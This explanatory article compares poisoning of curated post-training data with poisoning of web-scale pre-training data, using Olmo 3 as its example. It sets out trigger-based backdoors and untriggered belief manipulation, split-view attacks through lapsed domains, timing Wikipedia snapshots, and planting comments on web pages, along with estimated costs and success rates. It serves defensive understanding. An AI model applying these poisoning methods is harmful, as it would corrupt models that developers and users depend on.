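# Poisoning curated post-training data compared with poisoning web-scale pre-training data

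## How language models are trained and what data poisoning is

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to predict text from a huge corpus that comes mostly from the public web. Developers then train them to act as assistants, using much smaller datasets that the developers select, filter and check. Security researchers disagree about how exposed these smaller datasets are and how much harm an outsider can do through the larger corpus alone.

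### The training sequence

Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists each source of training data for the institute's models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its figures are a good guide to the order and relative size of the training stages, but a weaker guide to what any commercial developer uses.

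In pre-training, the first stage, each example is a document, such as a news article, a forum thread or a file of program code, stripped down to plain text. The model works through it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adjusts its parameters to predict the next token better. No one supplies a question or a marked answer. The Olmo 3 corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of the tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code on GitHub, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04%. The data therefore comes from people who have put something online, most of whom have never heard of the model.

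Developers use programs to select from this material. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules to filter out spam, excessive repetition, odd lengths and languages other than English cut these to about 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each document for quality, and the team dropped the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic and repeated the best documents up to seven times. Reading the final corpus nonstop at one document a second would take a person more than 120 years.

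Many recipes now add a phase called mid-training, which continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller and richer mixture of data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the generation before Olmo 3, describes introducing such a mixture late in training and reports gains on many benchmarks. Olmo 3's mixture has 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of the pre-training corpus. A typical example is a multiple-choice question that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote from a Reddit post and its comments. Mathematics problems, code and worked reasoning from other models make up much of the rest. More than a fifth of the tokens still come from the open web, as high-scoring Common Crawl pages. A last phase of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, teaches the model to handle long documents. Two thirds of the text in this phase comes from the mid-training mixture.

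Post-training begins after this. The figures here are for the 32-billion-parameter "Think" version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a prompt paired with the answer the model should give, such as a competition problem and its full solution. The SFT dataset has 2.25 million examples, and the team trained on it twice. Few of the examples originated with the developer. About 753,000 come from the mathematics part of OpenThoughts 3, a public collection, and 76,000 start from prompts in WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Other companies' models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. The team then removed examples with unclear licences or unfinished reasoning, and code that failed its tests.

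Preference training uses judgments of which of two answers is better, so each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the judgments, and training rewards the model for answers that people would favour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. Olmo 3 uses DPO on 200,000 pairs, none of them judged by a person. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, relying on the gap in ability between the two.

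The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each training example is a task and a way to check the result, with no answer for the model to imitate. The model attempts the task, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, a program compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0; for code, it runs test cases. Olmo 3 also includes ordinary chat at this stage, scored by another language model, so not every reward is strictly verifiable. Olmo 3's roughly 105,000 prompts for this stage come largely from datasets that other research groups had released. An attacker would have to tamper with a task, a reference answer or a check to poison this stage.

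### Poison, triggers and how to count them

Suppose someone wants chatbots to recommend pear cake whenever a user mentions Little Wenbury, a fictional village. This person publishes 400 web pages in which mentions of Little Wenbury are followed by mentions of pear cake, and all 400 end up in a developer's pre-training corpus. Planting pages in training data to change a model's behavior in this way is called data poisoning, and the pages are called the poison.

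If the attack works, the model has a backdoor: a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger here is the name of the village, so users who never mention it get a normal assistant. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, counts any conditional pattern as a trigger, not only a fixed phrase, since experimenters have used themes and changes of language as well as single words. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rare strings, which the attacker must later get into the model's input, from ordinary phrases, which can appear there without further effort. Little Wenbury would be an ordinary phrase if the village existed.

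The poison count is 400, whatever the size of the corpus. The poisoning rate is the share of the dataset that those 400 pages make up, and it depends on the unit. Against the Olmo 3 corpus it is about one document in 9.7 million. If each page runs to 1,000 tokens, it is about one token in 15 million, because the average document in that corpus is longer. The same count gives very different rates at different stages:

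| Stage in Olmo 3 | Size | Share made up by 400 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.87 billion documents | 1 in 9.7 million |
| Mid-training | 236 million documents | 1 in 590,000 |
| SFT | 2.25 million examples | 1 in 5,600 |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | 1 in 500 |
| RLVR | 105,000 prompts | 1 in 260 |

Diluting the poison in a large corpus makes it harmless only if the outcome depends on the proportion of documents that are poisoned, and some experiments suggest that it depends on the number of them instead. Both figures refer to the documents the model trains on. If an attacker publishes 400 pages, a duplicate filter might remove most of them, and the developer might repeat a few that score well for quality. Experimenters usually skip this filtering and repetition. Hu and colleagues put their poison straight into the corpus at random positions, as did Zhang,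 Rando and colleagues (2024) in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, so their results concern what happens once poisoned text is in the corpus.

To measure the backdoor, a tester asks the poisoned model 1,000 questions that mention Little Wenbury. If 620 of the answers recommend pear cake, the attack success rate (ASR) is 62%. Some of those answers might have recommended pear cake even without the poison, so the tester also needs to ask the same questions of a model that never saw it. As a second control, the tester asks the poisoned model questions that don't mention the village, to see whether it recommends pear cake there too. Hu and colleagues ran both controls.

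An ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In their headline figures, Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts shows the planted behaviour; they report single-attempt figures separately. They reason that the trigger will appear many times in the inputs to a widely used model, and the attacker needs only one success. If each answer from a model independently had an 8% chance of recommending pear cake, the model's ASR would be 8% with one attempt and about 93% with 32 (1 − 0.92³²).

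A planted behaviour persists if it is still measurable after further training on clean data. Suppose the 62% came from a test right after SFT, and that clean preference training and RLVR bring it down to 8%, while an unpoisoned model recommends pear cake 1% of the time. The backdoor is much weaker but has still persisted. Zhang and colleagues similarly call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with unpoisoned models. Comparing the model with itself before post-training would be harder, since a model fresh from pre-training does not reliably hold a conversation. Persistence is a fairly low bar, since an attack can meet it even if it rarely succeeds.

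Poison can also work without a trigger. The pear-cake enthusiast could publish pages that praise pear cake wherever dessert comes up, without mentioning the village. If this works, the model becomes more likely to recommend pear cake to anyone who asks about dessert. Zhang and colleagues called this belief manipulation and tested it with 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. They counted a success when the model gave the attacker's preferred statement a higher probability than its opposite. This is not an ASR in the strict sense, because no input contains a trigger.

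A triggered backdoor and an untriggered preference carry different risks. A tester who does not know the name Little Wenbury is unlikely to find the backdoor, and the model can still do well on every standard benchmark. Any question about dessert may reveal the untriggered preference, but it affects far more people, and a tester has to know what an unpoisoned model would have answered to recognize it. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish triggered backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, a general shift in what a model refuses or permits, and note that one attack can produce both.

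### Three attackers

The discussion so far assumes that the attacker can add examples to a dataset, but people differ greatly in which datasets they can reach. Li and colleagues sort attackers by whether they have access to training data, the model's weights (its parameters), adapters (small add-on files that modify a model), or a fine-tuning service that accepts customers' data. Sorting attackers by their position relative to the developer is more useful for comparing web text with curated data.

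In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues, the attacker can only publish on the web. The attacker does not know the model's design or the format in which it will later hold conversations, cannot choose when in training the poison appears, and takes no part in post-training. Both teams limit the poison to at most 0.1% of the pre-training tokens. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, more than twice what Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute together. Both teams also report results at much lower rates, which are a better guide to what a single person could manage.

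Contributors to a post-training dataset have more direct access to a model's training data than people who only publish web pages. A contributor might be an annotator, a researcher who releases problems with test cases, or a user whose chatbot conversations later go into a public dataset. Contributors supply examples but don't control which ones the developer keeps. Zhang and colleagues write that access to post-training data "enables more potent attacks, but is arguably less practical", because developers often check their proprietary datasets by hand. The number of outside contributors varies by developer. Olmo 3's published source lists include a great deal of outside material, but most commercial models have no comparable list.

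An insider works for the developer, or for a company that supplies it with data or labelling. Depending on the job, an insider may be able to add examples after the filters have run, alter the provenance record (where an example came from and who has handled it) or change the check that scores answers in RLVR. Some could edit the weights directly and would not need to poison any data. Curation (choosing, filtering and checking examples before training) gives little protection against someone who carries it out.

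Much of the dispute over curated data arises because people have different attackers in mind. Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as "usually privately curated and safe" when setting up an experiment on an attacker who can only publish web pages. That is a reasonable description of this attacker's direct access, but a contributor might still slip bad examples past the checks, or an insider past colleagues. The web publisher may not need access to the curated datasets either, since a backdoor planted in pre-training would reach the finished assistant if it persisted through post-training, even if the curated data contained no bad examples.

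## The case that curated post-training data is hard to poison

Several writers say that post-training data is harder to poison than web text, because an attacker has to get examples into a collection that the developer commissions or assembles, and then past the developer's checks. Some make this claim much more strongly than others.

### Three versions of the claim

Zhang and colleagues make the most cautious claim, which covers only proprietary datasets. They call poisoning these datasets "arguably less practical" than poisoning pre-training data because they "are often manually verified and heavily curated", while pre-training corpora are too large for anyone to verify completely. The claim would hold even if poisoning post-training data were merely more expensive or more likely to get the attacker caught.

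Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as "usually privately curated and safe", but they don't address how hard it is to attack. Most post-training datasets could be clean simply because few people have tried to poison them.

Luca Vauda makes the strongest version of the claim that curated data is hard to poison in *New SPY Lab's Paper*, a blog post about the work of Zhang and colleagues. He describes the datasets for SFT and DPO as "usually curated and verified (and it is nearly impossible to poison them)". Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to proprietary data and call poisoning it "less practical". A few successful, low-effort attacks by ordinary annotators would refute Vauda's version, but Zhang and colleagues could still be right that the web is easier to poison.

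None of the three sources tests its claim. Vauda offers no evidence for his remark. The Zhang and Hu teams chose their clean post-training data themselves, so neither tried to get a bad example past a reviewer. Zhang's team also found that some of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preference judgments, were unsafe, and removed them with a safety classifier. This doesn't contradict the team's claim, because HH-RLHF is not proprietary, but human preference labels alone had not kept the unsafe answers out.

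Other researchers disagree. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) calls fine-tuning the "arguably more accessible attack surface", and Li and colleagues write that organisations typically collect instruction data from crowdworkers or open-source communities and struggle to vet it. Some of this disagreement is about who is doing the training, since a company that adapts a model with a downloaded dataset is in a different position from a large developer that pays for its own.

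### Access, authorship and secrecy

The simplest reason to trust post-training data is that the public cannot add to it. Hu and colleagues describe post-training as a stage that "arbitrary web participants cannot reach". This is true when a developer writes or commissions all of its data. The recipe in the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), for a model that uses software tools, draws on 12 private datasets in areas such as financial research and medical tasks. Someone who can only publish web pages cannot add directly to such a collection. Annotators and employees can, so this argument does not rule out poisoning by them.

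Other recipes are much more open. *Rufus-Air* (2026) took every prompt and answer in its SFT mixture from 17 public datasets, used the records as distributed, and commissioned no new human annotation. None of the three versions describes that model well.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes an intermediate case. Its chat examples start from prompts that members of the public typed into chatbots, but another company's model writes several candidate answers and an NVIDIA model picks the best. A stranger could therefore get a trigger into the data through a prompt, but would also have to get the answering model to produce the planted behaviour. As an exception, NVIDIA used about 21,700 web research transcripts from a public dataset unchanged, after removing those not cleared for commercial use.

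A second reason is that the developer knows who wrote the data, so it can trace a bad example to an annotator and throw out everything else that person submitted. Annotators under contract also risk losing their wages. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese preference data, describes a team of 29 professional annotators who all had bachelor's degrees and worked regular office hours. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA project in which two vendors supplied more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. They had relevant degrees for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages.

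Contracts keep out anonymous strangers and give hired contributors and insiders a reason to behave. They don't prevent a determined person from taking the job, and with 6,400 annotators the developer relies heavily on its vendors. The entry requirements test competence, so a saboteur with a chemistry degree would qualify to work on science questions.

In many recent recipes, though, models write most of the answers. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA regenerated its mathematics and science answers with Kimi K3 and its mathematical proofs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Human contributors have less opportunity to poison the answers in such a dataset, but the developer has to trust models that other companies trained on data it has not seen.

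Developers also keep the format and content of their data secret. Chat models use a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers, to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. An outsider who knew the template could publish web text that looked exactly like the conversations in post-training. To simulate an attacker who didn't know it, Zhang and colleagues imitated the templates of five other models, and Hu and colleagues used 32 templates, excluding the one their own model would use.

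This hinders only the web publisher, since annotators need to know the format to do their work. It is also of limited use against a publisher who doesn't imitate conversations, and Hu and colleagues had more success with poison in ordinary prose.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how well the data is curated. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their alignment data, examined whether they filter human preference data. Meta's Llama 2 report describes managers who reviewed annotations by hand, but this seems to apply only to the SFT data. For Llama 3, the survey could not establish whether the cleaning steps covered the preference data used to train the reward model (the model that scores answers in RLHF). It is therefore hard to confirm the claim that proprietary datasets are "often manually verified".

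### Size and review

People can read a small dataset in full. One alternative recipe for Palmyra x6 had about 608 transcripts, which one person could read in a few weeks. At least three annotators judged each of the 40,476 examples in HelpSteer3-Preference. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share. If so, an attacker needs about as many bad examples in a small dataset as in a large one, and a reader is more likely to come across them in the small one.

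SFT datasets for large models are often too big for people to read in full. The dataset for *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model for mathematics and web research, has 4,921,933 examples. One person reading an example a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 41 working years to finish. A rich developer could afford to hire a hundred readers, who would finish in about five months, but the published accounts mostly describe people checking samples while software checks the rest.

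*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of training the Swiss model Apertus, describes how volunteers labelled a representative subset of the SFT data to calibrate an automatic classifier, which then labelled the whole set. NVIDIA also combined software with human checks when it filtered translated safety examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Software translated each example back into English, compared it with the original and discarded poor matches, about 10–15% in each language. People then looked at the highest- and lowest-scoring translations to see whether the filter was working. A poisoned example with a middling score would have escaped that manual check.

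Reading the data can stop a malicious contributor, and sometimes an insider whose colleagues also read it, but only if the reader recognises the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) gives reason to doubt that readers will, since its poisoned fine-tuning data survived defences that inspect the data.

Several people usually review human-written data and human judgments. *Command A* (2025), the report on a model from Cohere, describes internal annotators specially trained in tool use. Different annotators reviewed each of their SFT examples several times, and at least three voted on each preference. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the predecessor of NVIDIA's preference dataset, at least two people reviewed every annotation, and the vendor and researchers discarded about half of the annotations.

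For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five annotators independently compare two answers on a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree most, discard the example if those scores differ by more than 2, and otherwise round their average to the nearest whole number. Suppose two honest annotators score a pair 2 and a saboteur scores it −3. The scores differ by 5, so the example is discarded. If the honest annotators both give 1 and the saboteur gives −1, the example is kept, but its average of 0.33 rounds to a tie, and the team doesn't train its reward models on ties.

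Under these rules, a pair gets a winner only if all three remaining scores favour the same answer. A lone saboteur can spoil examples but can't reverse a preference unless two other annotators are colluding or mistaken. This protects well against a single contributor but not against an insider who can edit the scores after the vote.

Automatic checks cover far more data. For ZGCM-1, the developers first applied fixed rules, then used a model to grade examples for educational value and sound logic. The Palmyra x6 team required each transcript to include tool use and a final answer, and a panel of two models then decided whether to keep, rewrite or remove it. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's software engineering data, a program rejected transcripts with malformed commands, leftover debugging code or edits that the model never tested. NVIDIA also removed duplicate coding problems. Deduplication could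 remove a poisoned example submitted hundreds of times, but probably not hundreds of reworded versions.

Some filters remove very little. Ettinger and colleagues filtered Olmo 3's reasoning data by source, format and accuracy, and for most of the data each phase removed between 0 and 1%. The data may already have met these standards, but none of them concerns hidden behaviour.

Most of these checks are designed to detect poor work, which a competent saboteur would avoid. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) gives an example. After teams had reviewed their own answers, a model rated each one for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and completeness, and answers with low ratings went back to the team leads. The ratings did not measure whether an answer followed the ethical framework that the dataset was supposed to teach, so a well-written answer that broke the framework could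 score highly and avoid the extra review.

Quality control of annotators has a similar focus. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes training tasks, attention tests and audits of annotators' written reasons, and the team removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. The team also looked for "active adversarial behavior", but its examples were copied feedback and suspected use of AI to write the reasons. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a mathematical study of how to pay and assess annotators, assumes that annotators choose how well to do the job, and explicitly does not assume bad intentions. This is sensible for most annotators, but it doesn't show a developer how to catch someone who works carefully and wants the model to misbehave.

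### Automatic graders

RLVR gives contributors fewer ways to poison the model because the dataset contains no answers for the model to imitate. When Cohere trained Command A to write code, the reward was the share of tests the model's program passed, or −1.0 if the response contained no valid code. To plant a behaviour through such a reward, an attacker has to make attempts that show the behaviour score higher than attempts that don't.

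This is a serious obstacle for web publishers and for contributors who can supply only answers or ratings. It is less of an obstacle for contributors who write the tasks or the tests, because a program can pass every test and still do something harmful that no test covers. Insiders can change the grader itself.

Bad tests can pass an execution check. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) started with 17,861 software repair tasks that had already passed one, meaning their tests failed on the broken code and passed once the known fix was in place. A language model then examined each task by writing trial patches and scoring them with the same program that would score the model being trained. It rejected 30.0% of the tasks because their tests were too loose and another 17.6% because their tests were too restrictive. Carelessness could explain all of these defects, but a test that someone had loosened on purpose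 could pass the same execution check.

### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance focuses more on deliberate tampering. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's accompanying announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommends the document to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Its advice is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, but parts of the document also address developers of large models.

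The agencies ask organisations to record where data came from and every change to it in a cryptographically signed ledger that allows additions but no silent edits. They recommend hashes, short codes computed from a file, to show whether anyone has altered it. They also want digital signatures on datasets for fine-tuning, RLHF and other post-training, with each revision signed by the person who makes it. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should stop the run and audit the data. The agencies explicitly name insider threats, and they ask for the same security standards for user feedback as for other training data.

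These measures are most useful against someone who alters data after collection, including an insider who would otherwise leave no trace. They do less against examples that were already poisoned when a contributor submitted them. A valid signature shows who submitted an example and that nobody has changed it since, but the example may have been harmful when it was signed. Knowing who submitted it still helps an investigator once someone has found a problem.

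To catch bad content itself, the agencies recommend searching for statistical anomalies and cleaning the data before every round of training or fine-tuning. In discussing web-scale data, they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and warn that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers. Their warning about models that "may themselves have been trained on compromised data" also applies to the many developers who use other companies' models to write SFT answers. The agencies suggest that buyers require dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products are free of known compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify a poisoned dataset if nobody had yet discovered the poison.

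## How outsiders can get text into pre-training data

Anyone can publish a web page, but a model trains on it only if a crawler collects it, the developer uses that crawl and the filters keep it. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps for the corpus used to train the first OLMo models. The team used 25 of the 97 snapshots that Common Crawl had released by February 2024. The first round of cleaning kept only English pages and removed repeated paragraphs, which cut the data from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7. Further filters removed badly formatted text and sentences that a classifier scored as hateful or obscene. Much of the removed material was non-English text and site menus, so an English article was more likely to be kept than these totals suggest.

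None of these filters is designed to detect poison. Zhang and colleagues think a toxicity filter might catch some harmful answers and a fluency filter might catch gibberish, but they expect most filters to miss English prose that favours one product over another, because it has none of the usual faults.

### Expired web addresses

Poisoning a dataset would be easier for an attacker who knew in advance what it was going to include. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two cases where this is possible. The first is large image datasets, which maintainers often publish as lists of web addresses with a caption for each image, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage them from distributing the images themselves. Each user downloads the images afresh, so whoever controls an address at that moment decides which image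 the user gets. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

An attacker can legally gain control of an address by buying its domain name after the previous owner stops paying for it. In 2022, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the lapsed ones were for sale. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, or about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. A budget of $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of faces. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. About 0.1% of COYO-700M could be bought for $1,000 on the day it was released, because its makers had taken nearly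 a year to collect it.

People still download these lists. The team bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered every request with an error message. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none.

To prevent split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers publish a hash of each image, so users can discard any image that has changed. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and the team added a checking option to the most popular download tool. However, the checks also reject many harmless changes, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.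 The maintainers of LAION-400M made its hashes optional for this reason.

The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more had been released without hashes since their paper first appeared. Both points are fair, but the weakness matters mainly for models that learn from images. Dolma and similar corpora contain the text itself, so changing a page after the crawl does not affect them.

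### Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini and colleagues' other attack, which they call frontrunning, does apply to text. Many corpora include Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely reach a dataset. However, Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and publishes regular snapshots for them instead. If an attacker times an edit to be live when the snapshot software copies the article, the edit stays in that snapshot even if an editor undoes it a minute later.

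The snapshot software worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so it reached each one about as long after the start as it had the time before. This let the team predict when it would reach each article, mostly to within half an hour. From 18 months of edit history, they estimated that about 32% of the edits that editors undid had stayed up for more than an hour. They then calculated that an edit made at the best time would have a 6.5% chance, averaged over all articles, of getting into the snapshot before an editor undid it. The team made no edits to test this.

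An attacker would have to edit every Wikipedia article to poison 6.5% of them. The English edition has about six million articles and a snapshot takes nearly a day, so the attacker would need to make roughly 70 edits a second. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that rate limits and bans would probably prevent this. The 6.5% is more useful as the success rate of a single edit. Someone who made 1,000 edits could expect about 65 to appear in the snapshot, and could improve the odds for a particular article by editing it again after an editor undid the first attempt.

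Smaller Wikipedia editions were often more vulnerable. The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Snapshots of small editions finish sooner and vary less, which makes them easier to predict. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for much longer. They estimated that this would protect 89.5% of articles if the attacker didn't keep restoring the edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. Editors undo about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes but 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia,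 the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots.

### How much of a corpus this could poison

Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% figure to argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a pre-training corpus, the poisoning rate in most of their experiments. They multiplied 6.5% by Wikipedia's share of the OLMo corpus, which they give as 4.3%. The product is 0.28% of the corpus, though their paper prints 0.27%.

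The 4.3% is probably a mistake. Soldaini and colleagues list 4.3 *billion* tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in a corpus of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, count tokens with different software and give 3.7 billion out of 2,668 billion, which is also 0.14%. Developers sometimes repeat Wikipedia during training to increase its share, but the OLMo models trained on a sample of about 2 trillion tokens, so a 4.3% share would be 86 billion tokens, or 20 times all the Wikipedia text in Dolma.

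With the lower share, the estimate falls to about 0.009% of the corpus:

| Corpus | Wikipedia's share of tokens | Share an attacker could poison |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, as Zhang and colleagues give it | 4.3% | 0.28% |
| OLMo, from the published token counts | 0.14% | 0.009% |
| Olmo 3 | 0.04% | 0.003% |

This is well below the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues wanted to justify, but above 0.001%, the lowest rate at which one of their attacks clearly persisted through post-training.

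Even the lower figures hold only if the attacker edits every article at the best moment and nobody blocks the edits. Carlini and colleagues counted articles, while Zhang and colleagues applied the same percentage to tokens. The percentages match only if the attacker replaces the whole text of each article and the affected articles are of average length. Adding one paragraph to each would poison far fewer tokens, and the edited articles would still have to pass the developer's filters. The estimates are therefore best read as upper limits for Wikipedia alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could also publish elsewhere.

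### Comments on ordinary web pages

Most pre-training text comes from ordinary websites. Common Crawl supplies about 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's corpus, while Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in it. The defences for Wikipedia don't transfer to ordinary websites. Carlini and colleagues note that nobody reviews changes across the whole web, and that Common Crawl has no trusted clean copy to compare pages against. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies whether an attacker could poison pages on other people's sites through comment sections and forums. The pear-cake enthusiast would no longer need a website, and could use software to post comments about Little Wenbury under thousands of travel posts. Propaganda campaigns already use such software on social media.

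Graf and colleagues developed HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how likely a comment is to reach a training corpus. It multiplies three probabilities: that a page accepts the comment, that the comment is still there after software extracts the page's plain text, and that the page then survives filtering. The team used saved pages from Common Crawl and didn't post anything on real sites. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then processed the pages with tools that Olmo 3's developers had used.

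| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The planted comment had little effect on whether a page passed the filters, which depended mostly on the rest of the page. About 5.5% of the altered pages passed all three filters, compared with 7.2% when the team left the original comments in place. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reworded the planted comments over several rounds with feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate didn't improve significantly.

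Graf and colleagues estimate how many pages an attacker would have to try by dividing the number of documents needed by the probability of inclusion. They set the target at 250 documents, based on the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. If the probability of inclusion is 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which the team considers feasible with automated posting.

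The figure of 190,000 is too high in one respect, because an attacker could skip the roughly 97% of those pages that have no comments. A comment on a page that accepts it has about a 4% chance of surviving extraction and filtering, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough.

Other features of the estimate make the attack look easier than it is. In a separate count of pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% let people post without an account. Their planted comments also replaced ones that moderators and spam filters had already accepted, so the estimate doesn't include the risk of rejection. They acknowledge that protections on the websites' servers could lower the real success rate. All the pages came from Common Crawl, but a real attacker would waste some comments on pages that the next crawl missed. Commercial developers may also use different crawlers and filters.

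Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Olmo 3's corpus. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a share of pages before filtering and the second is a share of the finished corpus. A 37.5-word comment would also make up only about 3% of the average document in the Olmo 3 corpus, which has about 1,500 tokens. It isn't clear that 250 pages with one such comment each would work as well as 250 documents written entirely by the attacker. When the team trained small models on poison of this kind, the models came to favour the attacker's preferred brand, but clean SFT removed most of the effect in the larger of these models.

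Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which protects well against backdoors with unusual triggers but much less against poison that promotes a product without using a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting with GPT-4o mini on pages that had passed all the filters. Claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. When an attack paired a trigger with gibberish, both survived in only 1.2% of documents. When an attack paired a trigger with harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70.0% but the trigger in only 6.7%.

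Some ways of placing text on other people's pages, such as advertising, don't work. The team also examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages and found no text advertisements in the saved files. Common Crawl saves pages before their scripts run, and most slots are empty until then. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in full, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text didn't become part of the page. A few slots contained text, but none of it came from advertisers.

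Developers could prevent much of the poisoning through comments by removing comments when they extract text, but they would also lose useful discussions. Graf and colleagues also suggest flagging pages that accept comments without an account, or comparing copies of a page from different crawls to see what visitors have added. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast people post. The team expects developers working in languages with less online text to be at greater risk, because the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the data. If developers publish their filters, attackers can also test comments against them before posting.

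### The Pravda network

Propagandists may already have tried to get text into training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested leading chatbots in 2025 on false claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian propaganda websites. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. One possible explanation is that the network's articles had entered the models' training data. Researchers have since disputed this explanation, because many chatbots search the web before answering and could have found the claims that way.

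A chatbot's answer alone rarely shows whether a claim came from training data or from search. A link to one of the network's articles suggests search, although the claim might also have been in the model's training data. Testing the same model with search switched off would be more informative, as would asking about claims that first appeared after its training data ended. Even a model that repeated an older claim without searching could have learned it from another site that carried the same story.

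If the claims come from search, the developer can block the network's sites and the answers should change at once. Blocking the sites doesn't change a model that has already learned the claims in training. Search is also easier for a propagandist, who needs only one page to rank well for the right question and doesn't have to wait for a new model.

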